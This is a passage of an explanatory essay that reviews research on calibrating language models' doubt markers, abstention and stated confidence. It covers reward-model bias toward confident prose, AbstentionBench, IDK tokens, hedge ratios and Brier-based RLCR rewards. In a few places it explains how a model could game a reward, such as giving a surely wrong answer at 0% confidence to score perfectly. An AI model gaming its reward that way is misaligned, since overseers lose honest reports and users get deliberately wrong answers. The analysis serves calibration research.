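Preference training does affect how a model uses the marker, because raters see it along with the answer. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters often prefer a confident answer that is slightly wrong to an accurate one that hedges, and that reward models learn this preference. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) supports part of this argument. It found that reward modelling gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with added expressions of certainty 0.82, and hedged statements −1.86. Human judgements were also biased against hedges, but not in favour of expressions of certainty.

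In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) attached random confidence scores out of ten to pairs of answers from a standard test set, each pair containing one preferred and one rejected answer. When two copies of the same answer differed only in the confidence score, the reward models consistently favoured the copy with the higher score, even for rejected answers. When the researchers gave rejected answers scores of 7 to 10 and preferred answers 0 to 3, the reward models chose far more of the rejected answers than before.

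Training two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, against ordinary reward models generally improved accuracy but worsened both calibration and discrimination. Reward models' training data rarely includes confidence scores, so their tendency to reward high scores may be a by-product of what they learned about confident prose. If raters had preferred modesty, the same process would have produced more hedging, but that hedging would still have been unrelated to the models' errors.

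### Does post-training always make abstention worse?

The evidence on whether post-training discourages doubt is mixed, although the incentives suggest that it should. In tests by Yin and colleagues, models trained to follow instructions recognised unanswerable questions better than the base models they came from, which had only been pretrained.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is a larger test of 20 models, mostly from 2024 and early 2025, on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions rest on a false premise or ask about events after the model's training. Others leave out a necessary fact. For example, one asks how much medicine to give a dog prescribed 5 milligrams per kilogram, but doesn't state her weight. A reply counted as an abstention if it declined to give a direct answer, expressed uncertainty or pointed out what was missing.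 A small model classified the replies and was right on 88% of a sample that people checked.

To separate the effects of different kinds of training, Kirichenko and colleagues followed one family of models, Tülu 3, through three stages:

| Stage | What the model learns from | Effect on abstaining when it should |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Examples of good responses, which it learns to imitate | Mostly better, but sharply worse when the question left out a necessary fact |
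| Direct preference optimization | Pairs of responses, one preferred to the other, without a separate reward model | Mostly better |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | Whether its answers to maths problems and checkable instructions are right | Worse |

The drop in the last stage is consistent with a reward for right answers, which gives no credit for abstaining. The researchers also compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, and found that the reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average when they should have. That comparison is weaker evidence about rewards, because developers had trained both reasoning models to imitate reasoning written by other models. Letting the reasoning models think for longer generally raised accuracy but either did not improve abstention or made it worse.

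Premise 2 holds if it means only that ordinary post-training contains nothing that reliably ties a doubt marker to the model's own errors. It is too strong if it means that post-training always weakens doubt, because examples and preferences can teach a model to abstain on recognisable kinds of question. But learning to abstain on those questions doesn't teach the model to doubt the answers it is likely to get wrong. The drop on questions with a missing fact suggests that what the model learns depends on which kinds of question the training data include. A reward for correctness alone doesn't teach abstention at all.

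### Doubt that leaves the answer in place

A doubt marker can influence an answer only if it comes before the answer, where the model reads it as it continues writing. Kirichenko and colleagues looked for this influence by letting the judge read the models' reasoning as well as their replies. The reasoning contained more expressions of uncertainty, but the models still gave definite answers and often made up the missing facts. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that large reasoning models can internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems, yet fail to abstain when a problem is unsolvable.

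However, some of the doubt in the reasoning was indiscriminate. When the judge took the reasoning into account, it also counted more abstentions on answerable questions, especially for models such as s1, whose training encourages them to write "Wait" and criticise themselves at length. Because this kind of doubt also appears when a question has a good answer, a model that ignores it is not ignoring good information.

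The coin experiments better support premise 3, because there the starting confidence could be exactly right and the revision still wrong. In ordinary questions, an accurate marker showing low confidence also doesn't identify a better answer. If a model correctly gives Tchaikovsky a 30% chance and every other composer less, it has reason to look the concerto up, but not yet to name someone else.

A prompt can strengthen the link between doubt and action. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the user's message) describing when a model should not answer. With this prompt, both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more often when they should, without abstaining needlessly much more often. The researchers still think the prompt is unlikely to fix the underlying weakness in reasoning about uncertainty. A model could follow the prompt by matching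 questions to the descriptions, which would not help with a question that looks ordinary but lies outside its knowledge.

### Is a checked training signal necessary, sufficient or both?

The premises support the conclusion that a doubt marker alone is not sufficient for calibrated revision. To conclude that a training signal tied to a check is necessary, we would also need the premise that only such a check can link confidence to errors. Base models and ensembles both look like counterexamples to that premise.

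The premises also don't show that a checked signal is sufficient. Premise 3 counts against this, because a reward for accurate confidence in first answers doesn't test later revisions, and neither does a marker. Training calibrated revision directly requires checking what the model does after new evidence arrives. A marker isn't strictly necessary for measuring confidence, since repeated samples can be used instead.

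### The objection from base models

If pretraining already gives a model well-calibrated confidence, a marker might only need to expose it. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) give good evidence in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that pretraining does this. They ran more than 650 evaluations on trivia and maths questions, with models of half a billion to about 70 billion parameters, and measured confidence by the agreement among 50 sampled answers to each question. Base models were well calibrated in nearly all evaluations where they answered directly, and small models were calibrated about as well as large ones.

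They explain this through the loss that pretraining minimises. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text that actually came next. Suppose that on a group of questions the model puts probability *q* on its favourite answer, and this answer is right in a fraction *a* of cases. The part of the average loss that depends on *q* is:

−*a* ln *q* − (1 − *a*) ln(1 − *q*)

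The loss is lowest when the model's confidence, *q*, equals its accuracy, *a*. A model that is 70% confident but right 60% of the time has a loss of about 0.696. Lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce the loss to about 0.673. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss. They then assume that pretraining makes any such improvement that the model could easily learn. They only partly prove the remaining steps of their explanation, but its predictions did well in the experiments.

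To make the adjustment, a model must be able to predict the distribution of its answers before it starts writing. The researchers tested this by training small add-ons to predict that distribution from the question alone. Models whose add-ons succeeded tended to be well calibrated. Training an add-on requires only the model's own answers, not an answer key, so a developer might turn it into a marker that reports calibrated confidence without using a verifier at that stage.

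Pretraining already checks a base model's confidence. It scores each prediction against the text that actually followed, using log loss, which is a proper scoring rule. Base models' confidence therefore comes from a calibration-linked signal, even though nobody set out to train calibration. Kalai and colleagues similarly argue that if scaling a set of the model's probabilities by a common factor would lower its loss, training has not yet reached a minimum.

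The evidence suggests that calibration depends partly on the training loss. Many models were miscalibrated after post-training, usually because they were overconfident. Mistral-7B's base version and its version with only supervised fine-tuning were both trained on log loss. They were better calibrated than the version that had also gone through direct preference optimization, which uses a loss that isn't a proper scoring rule. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning.

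Long reasoning also worsened calibration on maths, even in base models. The theory predicts this because a model that has to work out an answer can't tell beforehand what it will be. These models were underconfident. On grade-school problems, their most frequent answer was almost always right, but it made up only a modest share of the 50 samples.

Exposing a base model's confidence would still leave three difficulties. First, pretraining checks predictions against text, and matching the text only sometimes means matching the truth. Nakkiran and colleagues expect their result to fail on questions that invite common misconceptions, where people often write the wrong answer. Second, they leave open whether a model's stated confidence is calibrated, and their measure of confidence requires many samples per question. Third, a calibrated base model still makes false statements. Kalai and colleagues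 show that if 20% of birthdays appear only once in the training text, we should expect a base model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

### The objection from ensembles and epistemic neural networks

Some systems are built to represent uncertainty. A deep ensemble, for example, is a set of networks that learn the same task from different random starting parameters. It is a practical way to make the comparison between models that distinguished uncertainty about the coin from uncertainty about the poet's birthplace. The uncertainty is measured by comparing the networks' predictions, so none of them has to learn to express doubt.

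In *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021), Osband, Wen and colleagues propose a design that needs less computation. An epistemic neural network takes a question and an extra random input, the index. If its prediction changes with the index, more data might resolve the uncertainty. Their version, the epinet, is a small network attached to a large one. It has a part that learns and a prior network, whose fixed parameters make the output vary with the index from the start. Through training, the first part comes to offset this variation where the data support doing so, and the remaining variation indicates what the system has not learned.

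Their example is a drawing that a network labels "rabbit" or "duck" with a 50% chance of each. The two possible reasons for the 50% lead to different predictions about the labels that two people would give:

| Reason for the 50% | Both say "rabbit" | They disagree | Both say "duck" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drawing is ambiguous | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| The network has too little data, but people would all agree | 50% | 0% | 50% |

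A joint prediction covers several outcomes together. On ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, a network with an epinet made better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100 networks and had fewer parameters than two of those networks. The epinet made little difference to predictions for single images. *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022) also reports a large advantage in joint predictions for little extra computation. These were image classifiers, so the results don't show how well the design would work in a large language model.

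These systems also learn from proper scoring rules. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) points out that the usual log loss for classifiers is a proper scoring rule, as is the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Osband and colleagues trained their epinets on log loss for single images. Without data and a loss, an ensemble would be a collection of random networks, and their disagreement would carry no information about any particular question.

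### What the reply concedes to architecture

The loss explains only part of what these systems do. *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) attributes the variety within a deep ensemble to its random starting points. In the epinet, the initial variation comes from the fixed prior network. An ordinary network and an epinet can learn from the same loss and do equally well on single images, yet differ greatly in their joint predictions because their architectures differ. However, the designers also tuned the prior by trying different settings, so feedback from results helped to shape the architecture.

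Osband and colleagues prove that a system with low log loss on single predictions can still choose actions no better than random guesses in some decision problems. If its log loss on joint predictions is low, its actions are close to the best available in any decision problem.

Joint predictions also matter for calibrated revision because they determine how one outcome should change the prediction of the next. The observer who has seen one head in two tosses gives two further heads a probability of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. The observer who has seen twenty in forty gives them 0.5 × 0.512 = 0.256. Distinguishing the two observers requires scoring both tosses jointly, because they give the first head the same probability. Pretraining does score sequences, because it scores each token given the ones before it, so text that reports successive observations also tests revision. Li and colleagues nevertheless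 found wrong weights in released models, and their results don't show whether pretraining failed to teach the right ones or later training damaged them.

A second-order learner is trained to report its own ignorance by predicting a distribution over probabilities, for example that the chance of heads is probably between 40% and 60%. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022) found that the losses proposed for such learners encourage them to overstate or understate their confidence, and that the learners' uncertainty does not shrink as the data grow. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, generalised the result and concluded that there seems to be no loss that rewards faithful reports of ignorance the way proper scoring rules reward accurate probabilities. A developer who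 wants a model to distinguish ignorance from chance may therefore need an architecture that can represent the difference, or a check on several related outcomes at once.

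## What happened when doubt markers were tried

If ordinary training leaves a doubt marker poorly connected to a model's errors, a model that is only told to use one should use it badly, and training against a check should help. Since 2024, researchers have tried markers that take their signal from an answer key, the next word of a text, or the model's own probabilities, as well as markers with no dedicated signal.

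### A marker trained against an answer key

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, compared the same marker with and without training. They instructed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, to reason step by step and to write the word "uncertain" in angle brackets whenever it was unsure of a fact. One copy received only this instruction. Another also went through two stages of training on 11,000 factual questions. It first imitated examples of reasoning that included such self-assessments, and then received a reward that depended on both the answer and the marker:

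| | With marker | Without marker |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | −2.0 |

Unlike a correctness-only reward, this reward depended on the doubt marker as well as on whether the answer matched an answer key. To discourage repetition, the researchers subtracted half a point for each marker after the second, up to a total of two points.

They then tested both copies on 1,100 held-out questions. The first three rows below are their figures, and the other three are calculated from those.

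| | Instruction only | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that were right | 29.7% | 46.6% |
| Answers with a marker | 30.0% | 57.5% |
| Wrong answers with a marker | 39.3% | 76.0% |
| Right answers with a marker | 8% | 36% |
| Marked answers that were wrong | 92% | 71% |
| Unmarked answers that were right | 39% | 70% |

Before training, 92% of the answers that carried a doubt marker were wrong, but the model left six in ten of its wrong answers unmarked. Training roughly doubled the share of wrong answers with a marker, but it also made the model mark over a third of its right answers. A marker therefore became weaker evidence of an error, multiplying the odds that an answer was wrong by about 5 before training and about 2 afterwards. The absence of a marker became stronger evidence that an answer was right, dividing those odds by about 1.5 before training and 2.7 afterwards.

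Some of the trained model's answers illustrate these numbers. When asked where the founder of the National Women's Party was born, it identified Alice Paul, wrote that it couldn't find her birthplace, and put the marker there. It correctly answered that England last won the World Cup in 1966, but attached the marker to a muddled afterthought. When asked which sport has positions called driver, bucket, hole and point, it answered golf without a marker, although the correct answer is water polo.

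### What the rewards make the marker mean

Let *p* be the chance that an answer is right, and suppose that writing the marker doesn't change it. The expected rewards are:

without the marker: 5*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 7*p* − 2

with the marker: 3.5*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 3.5*p*

The marker pays when 3.5*p* is greater than 7*p* − 2, which is when *p* is below 2/3.5, or about 57%. A model that maximised this reward would therefore use the marker to mean "this answer has less than a 57% chance of being right". In general, if marking costs *c* points when the answer is right and saves *g* points when it is wrong, it pays whenever *p* is below *g* / (*g* + *c*). Changing a single reward changes the meaning of the word:

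| Right, unmarked | Right, marked | Wrong, marked | Wrong, unmarked | Marking pays when *p* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.5 | 0 | −2 | 57% |
| 5 | 3.5 | 0 | −6 | 80% |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 20% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no threshold, because marking never matters |

The last row is the correctness-only reward. The third row is an earlier version that Guo and colleagues tried, and it provides a rough test of the calculation. The model trained on it marked 40.0% of its answers, compared with 57.5% for the final version, and about 17% of its right answers, compared with 36%, as expected from the lower threshold. Each result comes from a single training run, and the final version also added the penalty for repetition. But the instruction used the same word both times, so the difference suggests that the reward had a large influence on what the marker meant.

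A marker with a threshold can't distinguish a 10% chance of being right from a 50% chance. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that take several steps to answer, the trained model was right only 6.6% of the time and marked 94.6% of its answers. Marking that many is sensible under this reward, because nearly every answer falls below the 57% threshold, but it hardly helps a reader find the few right ones.

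The threshold would shift if writing the marker led the model to recheck its work, as writing "wait" can. Without the marker, an answer with a 70% chance of being right gets an average reward of 2.9. If the marker raised that chance to 85%, the average reward would be about 2.98, so the model would do better to use the marker even though an error was unlikely.

### How many errors the system caught

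In Guo and colleagues' system, a small classifier called a probe reads the model's activations around the marker and predicts whether each marked answer is wrong. The system retrieves documents only if the probe predicts an error. With the untrained model, 53.5% of the answers sent to retrieval were wrong, compared with 83.2% with the trained model. The system caught 15.1% of all wrong answers (128 of 848) with the untrained model and 88.2% (576 of 653) with the trained one. The marker and the probe produced these results together, and the probe also learned from answers whose correctness was known.

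The figures also conflict with others in the paper. Its appendix lists 649 marked answers from the trained model on these questions, of which 76.9%, or about 499, were wrong. A probe that examines only marked answers could not have caught 576 wrong ones. For the untrained model, 128 wrong answers at 53.5% precision would mean about 239 retrievals, but the appendix lists only 133 marked answers. The researchers also report that the probe caught 91.5% of the untrained model's marked wrong answers and 79.9% of the trained model's. Combining these rates with the appendix's counts gives a coverage of about 14% before training and 61% after. The improvement is still large, but the reported 88.2% coverage is doubtful.

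On six sets of factual questions, the model marked about 46% of its wrong answers before training and 82% after it. It marked about 3% of its right answers before training and 36% after. These figures correct Guo and colleagues, who write that the share of wrong answers with a marker rose from 37.97% to 58.70%. Those percentages must be shares of all answers, because in their table they and the percentages for marked right answers add up to the overall rate of marking.

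Accuracy on the six sets rose from 17.67% to 28.53% after training with the marker, but the whole gain could come from finishing the answer in the right format. The researchers judged correctness from a required answer line, which the untrained model included in only 58.90% of its responses and the trained model in 99.93%. If every response without that line counted as wrong, the untrained model was right on 30.0% of the responses it finished and the trained model on 28.5%. However, the responses that the untrained model left unfinished may have been to harder questions, which would make these two rates hard to compare.

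### Retrieval does the correcting

Guo and colleagues tested the system on 2,500 questions to see whether the marker leads to better answers. The model first answered without help. The system then decided whether to retrieve documents, and if it did, the model answered again with access to them.

| Set-up | Questions with retrieval | Final answers exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 0% | 25.9% |
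| Always retrieve | 100% | 28.4% |
| Untrained marker | 3.5% | 20.5% |
| Trained marker | 61.4% | 40.9% |
| Untrained stated confidence | 13.1% | 21.8% |
| Trained stated confidence | 48.1% | 41.6% |

Merely asking the model for a marker or a confidence figure did worse than never retrieving. Always retrieving lowered accuracy on two of the five question sets, so a good trigger for retrieval is valuable. But the comparison doesn't isolate the trigger's effect, because the trained models may also have been better at finishing their answers, and the experiment did not include a trained model that always retrieves.

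In this system, the model's doubt only determines whether a search runs, and the new evidence comes from outside the model. The final accuracy doesn't show how many answers changed from right to wrong because of the documents, or whether the model's confidence moved by the right amount. A marker can therefore help a system correct itself without teaching the model to adjust its confidence correctly.

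The researchers also examined whether the marker drives what the model does next. The probe predicted errors best from the middle layers, which suggests that the information is present before the model writes the marker. Altering the model's internal state at the marker changed its output less, on average, than altering it at random points in the reasoning. Guo and colleagues call this evidence suggestive. It is consistent with the marker mostly reflecting doubt that has built up during the reasoning.

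### The same model with a confidence figure

In the other half of their study, Guo and colleagues trained the model to write a probability after its answer. Higher confidence raised the reward when the answer was right and lowered it when the answer was wrong. (The main text and the appendix give different formulas for this reward, and only the appendix's is a proper scoring rule.) The expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after grouping answers by confidence, fell from 0.383 to 0.049. Accuracy hardly changed, from 34.5% to 35.8%.

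The reported expected calibration error (ECE) before training looks too low. The model's average confidence was then 86.9%, 52 points above its accuracy, and ECE can't be smaller than that gap. Training therefore probably improved calibration by more than reported. Average confidence fell to 40.3%, much closer to the model's accuracy.

Calibration improved unevenly. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the trained model's ECE was 0.211, hardly better than the untrained model's 0.242. The trained model answered 68.4% of the questions correctly, but its average confidence was only 54.5% even on its correct answers. It had gone from overconfident to underconfident, probably because it learned a level of caution that suited harder questions.

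The training lowered the model's confidence and also improved its discrimination between right and wrong answers. Before training, its confidence averaged about 93% on right answers and about 84% on wrong ones. Afterwards the two averages were 15 to 36 points apart, depending on the set of questions. Subtracting a fixed amount from every confidence figure would not have widened this gap.

Guo and colleagues also compared simpler remedies on another set of questions. Asking the untrained model whether its own answer was correct lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) only from 0.357 to 0.340. Rescaling the model's confidence figures to fit known results lowered it to 0.166 at best, and reinforcement learning lowered it to 0.036. The remedies that used information about correctness did better than asking the model to judge its own answer, which is consistent with the argument for using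 a signal checked against correct answers.

### A token that learns from the next word

An earlier marker took its meaning from ordinary text. Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, added a new token, IDK, to several models and continued pretraining them with a different loss. Whenever a model's top prediction was wrong, the loss moved part of the target from the correct token to IDK:

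target = (1 − λ) × correct token + λ × IDK

λ = ½ × (1 − probability of the correct token / highest probability of any token)

Suppose the text is "Paris is the capital of", and the model gives "Germany" 60% and "France" 30%. Then λ is ½ × (1 − 0.3/0.6) = 0.25, so the target becomes 75% "France" and 25% IDK. If the model had given "France" the highest probability, λ would be zero, and the loss would instead add a penalty for any probability on IDK.

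λ grows as the correct word becomes less probable relative to the wrong word the model ranks highest, which isn't quite the same as the uncertainty Cohen and colleagues say it reflects. If the correct word is "France" and the model gives it 1% and "Germany" 90%, λ is about 0.49, although the model is nearly certain. If the model gives "France" 10% and "Germany" 12%, λ is only about 0.08. The method needs no labelled answers, but it still relies on checking the model's predictions against the pretraining text.

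The largest model they tested was Mistral-7B. They measured its precision, the share of attempted answers that were right, and its recall, the share of all questions it answered correctly. On PopQA, a set of questions about less well-known facts, precision rose from 35.5% to 78.1% while recall fell from 35.5% to 20.5%. On TriviaQA, precision rose from 52.0% to 72.5% and recall did not fall. When the researchers trained the same model on the same text with the ordinary loss, both measures stayed about the same, so the extra text doesn't explain the improvement.

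The gain over methods that need no new token was smaller. The original Mistral model reached a precision of 68.7% on PopQA and 68.5% on TriviaQA when it declined to answer whenever repeated samples disagreed, with almost the same recall as the IDK model. The sampling method needs several passes, while the IDK model needs only one.

The IDK token could also easily lose its meaning. Without the factor of ½ and the penalty for needless use, the model learned to predict IDK almost everywhere. Even with both, training went wrong in the two smallest models, which had 70 and 160 million parameters. Of 200 responses examined in which the trained Mistral model failed to give the right answer, 68.5% repeated the wrong answer it gave before training, and in 9% it had previously been right. The experiment tested when a model should withhold an answer, but not how new evidence would affect its belief.

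### Tokens that repeat the model's own probability

LaMsS, a method from the carmaker Geely's AI lab, puts a doubt marker after every token. In *LaMsS*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2-7B ten "skepticism" tokens, numbered 0 to 9, and trained it to follow each ordinary token with one of them, using higher numbers for less probable tokens. They assigned these levels without checking whether the text was true. In their example, "France" has a probability of 0.0021 after "The capital of" and gets level 2, while "pigeon" has a probability of 0.000096 and gets level 4. The probability of "France" is fairly low partly because many other countries could follow. The skepticism tokens therefore record how surprising the text is, which is only loosely related to whether it is wrong.

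In a second stage, the model learned to answer the question "Are you sure?" about its own responses. The correct reply was "Sure" if the model had given its response a probability above 50%, and "Unsure" otherwise. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, its replies scored 0.73 for discrimination, where chance is 0.5, and 0.72 on subjects outside its fine-tuning data.

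When the researchers ignored the follow-up question and instead averaged the skepticism tokens in the response, the scores fell to 0.64 and 0.54. The markers were therefore close to useless on unfamiliar subjects, where the useful signal came from the follow-up question.

Wu and colleagues also trained a version in which "Sure" and "Unsure" depended on whether the response matched the answer key. It scored 0.67 on familiar subjects and 0.58 on unfamiliar ones, worse than the version that used the model's own probabilities. This is evidence against the view that markers need a check on correctness, but it is one test on one set of questions, and other experiments had more success with answer keys. The probabilities may have worked better because they contain more information than a single right-or-wrong verdict on an answer that could be a lucky guess. They also came from pretraining, which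 had already used log loss to score them against text. The result therefore weakens the claim that a developer must add a new check, but does not show whether any check is necessary.

### Hedges without a dedicated signal

Reasoning models already write "maybe" and "let me check" without special tokens. Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, asked how much these phrases reveal. They collected 5,455 answers from seven models on three multiple-choice tests and counted the hedges and the phrases that announce a check. From these they calculated a ratio:

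hedge-to-verify ratio = hedges / (checking phrases + 1)

A response with three hedges and two checking phrases scores 1, and one with no hedges scores 0. Of the 1,384 responses without a hedge, 1,330 (96.1%) were right. The researchers examined the other 54 and judged that eight were real errors and the rest were due to faulty grading or ambiguous questions. They did not examine the hedged responses in the same way, so the raw 96.1% is the better figure for comparing the two groups.

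The high accuracy applies only to the unhedged responses, which were a quarter of the total. Across all responses the models were right about 80.5% of the time, so they were right on about 75% of the hedged ones. Lack of hedging is therefore a good reason to trust an answer, but hedged answers are right too often to reject for the hedge alone. The models differed greatly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote no hedge in 53.3% of its responses and was right on 98.1% of those, while Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote only seven unhedged responses out of 775 and was right on four of them. The researchers could see only summaries of the reasoning for these two models and Grok 4.1 Fast.

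The ratio scored 0.75 for discrimination, about the same as the models' stated confidence. Combining the two raised the score to 0.79, while semantic entropy, which needed ten samples per question, scored 0.74. Pandey and colleagues warn that prompts or models could distort the measure by suppressing hedges or adding checking phrases without real checks. The abstract of *SELFDOUBT* for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 therefore presents the measure as a way to diagnose failures.

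These hedges correlate with errors even though the researchers added no training, which is evidence against the idea that a marker is useless without training. But the models had already been through extensive post-training, and a reward for correct answers may already have produced this correlation. Easy questions may also lead to both fewer hedges and more correct answers, so the hedges may partly measure difficulty. The study counted phrases in finished responses and did not record whether the model changed its answer after a hedge, so it doesn't show that the hedges caused anything.

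### Doubt added from outside

In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) found a single pattern in the activations of three small models that controlled how much they hedged. Adding the pattern made the models' answers more hesitant, and subtracting it made the answers more assertive. How much the models hedged was only moderately related to how much their answers varied between samples. For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation averaged 0.34 on three sets of questions.

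Ji and colleagues then adjusted the pattern for each question so that the model hedged more when its samples disagreed. The correlation rose to 0.55, and Llama's confident wrong answers fell from 32.4% of all responses to 22.3%. But right answers also fell, from 48.5% to 46.4%, and refusals rose from 19.1% to 27.9%. Mistral-7B changed in the same way.

Inserting doubt into the reasoning raised accuracy in an informal 2025 test of three reasoning models, with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. A blogger writing as martianlantern ran the test and described it in *Self Doubt Interventions on Chain-of-Thought*. As each model worked through grade-school maths problems, a program inserted "Wait! I seem to have made a mistake." at some point in the reasoning, whether or not there was a mistake, and let the model continue. Accuracy rose from about 58% to 70% in the smallest model, from the mid-70s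 to the high 70s in the middle one, and from the low to the high 80s in the largest.

This is the best evidence that a doubt marker can lead a model to revise its work without new information or training. However, the test compared adding the sentence only with adding nothing. The sentence also made the reasoning longer, and a neutral remark such as "Let me continue" might have helped as much. The models were trained to copy the output of DeepSeek-R1, which had been trained with a reward for correct answers, so they may have learned to recheck after "Wait" from that earlier training.

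The accuracy figures are also net changes, and martianlantern did not count corrected and spoiled answers separately. An increase of 12 points could mean that the model corrected 12 wrong answers in every 100 and spoiled no right ones, or that it corrected 30 and spoiled 18. The largest model became more accurate but stated 2 to 4% less confidence, although it was already underconfident. Its Brier score still improved slightly, from about 0.13 to between 0.11 and 0.12, which the rise in accuracy could explain.

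## Rewards that make stated confidence match accuracy

With the four rewards that Guo and colleagues chose, their marker means only that an answer is less than 57% likely to be right. A stated probability can be much more informative, provided that the model maximizes its expected reward by stating the true probability, whether that is 5% or 95%. Glenn Brier published a score with this property for weather forecasts in 1950, and most of the methods below build on it.

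### Proper scoring rules

Suppose an answer has a probability *p* of being right, and the model writes *q* beside it. An obvious penalty is the distance between *q* and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The expected penalty is then:

*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q* = *p* + (1 − 2*p*)*q*

The average penalty is linear in the stated confidence *q*, so it is always lowest at 0% or 100%. If the model's chance of being right, *p*, is 70%, stating 70% gives an average penalty of 0.42, while stating 100% gives only 0.30. A model trained on this penalty would learn to claim certainty whenever it was more likely right than wrong.

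The Brier score squares the distance, which changes the result:

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The model's stated confidence doesn't affect the second term, and the first is zero only when *q* equals *p*. The expected penalty for writing 70% is now 0.21, and for writing 100% it is still 0.30. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule because its expected penalty is lowest when *q* equals *p*. The log score is also proper, with a penalty of −ln *q* for a right answer and −ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one.

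The training program has no access to *p*. As Damani and colleagues point out, each answer is either right or wrong, and the probability reflects the model's limited information and computation. The score therefore doesn't distinguish errors caused by ignorance from errors caused by chance. If a model is right half the time on some group of questions, 50% is the best confidence for it to state, whatever the reason for its errors.

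### Correctness minus the Brier score

The Brier score alone is a dangerous reward, because the model chooses its answer as well as its confidence. It could write an answer that is certain to be wrong, put 0% beside it and get a perfect score. Damani and colleagues avoid this by adding the usual reward for correctness. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR:

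reward = correct − (*q* − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 or 0, so a right answer earns 2*q* − *q*² and a wrong one earns −*q*². The last column shows the average reward for an answer with a 70% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average at *p* = 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.45 |
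| 100% | 1 | −1 | 0.40 |

The general formula for the average is:

*p*(2*q* − *q*²) − (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The average reward is highest when *q* equals *p*, where it is *p*². Since *p*² grows with *p*, the model also maximizes its reward by giving the answer it considers most likely. If it gives Bruch a 60% chance and Tchaikovsky 30%, answering Bruch with 60% confidence earns 0.36 on average, while answering Tchaikovsky with 30% confidence earns 0.09. The reward therefore encourages both honesty and accuracy, with no trade-off between them. The confidence reward that Guo and colleagues used works on the same principle.

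When a model chooses among listed options and the correct one is known, a developer can minimise a scoring rule's score directly, without reinforcement learning. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) does this, and argues that reinforcement learning is the right tool when the training data show only whether the chosen option was correct.

### Why an added log score can fail

The log score is as proper as the Brier score, so we might expect it to work equally well in the same formula. If the model is honest, the average reward would be:

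*p* + *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)

The expected reward for an answer with an even chance of being right is 0.5 − ln 2, or about −0.19. An answer that is sure to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, earns 0. The model therefore does better to give such an answer than to try whenever its chance of being right is below about 65%.

A scoring rule can discourage accuracy if it penalizes a right answer that the model doubted much more than a wrong one. Suppose the penalty at confidence *q* is *S*(*q*, 1) for a right answer and *S*(*q*, 0) for a wrong one. Damani and colleagues show that the model still gets more reward for being accurate if the difference *S*(*q*, 1) − *S*(*q*, 0) stays below a fixed limit and the reward for correctness is at least as large as that limit. With the Brier score, the difference is (1 − *q*)² − *q*², or 1 − 2*q*, which is at most 1. With the log score, it is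 ln((1 − *q*)/*q*), which is 4.6 at a confidence of 1% and 6.9 at 0.1%. This difference grows without limit as *q* approaches 0, so no fixed reward for correctness is large enough.

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, a comparison from July 2026, gives an easier way to check the condition. A reward that is proper and favours confidence only in right answers is safe exactly when a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at stated confidence close to zero. Under RLCR, both earn 0 there. Under the log version, the reward for a right answer falls without limit as stated confidence approaches zero. A developer can still use the log score by scaling it down and excluding extreme confidence values. Multiplied by about 0.19, it meets the condition for any stated confidence above about 0.5%.

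### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from more than one paragraph. Each question came with eight paragraphs. The researchers removed both relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions, one from another third and neither from the rest, so that the model would see some questions it could not answer from the text. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and then a confidence figure. A second copy, the correctness-only model described earlier, gave a confidence figure only when the researchers asked for one during testing.

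The table shows results on HotpotQA and average results across six question sets that differ from the training data, including trivia, maths and science. A discrimination score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

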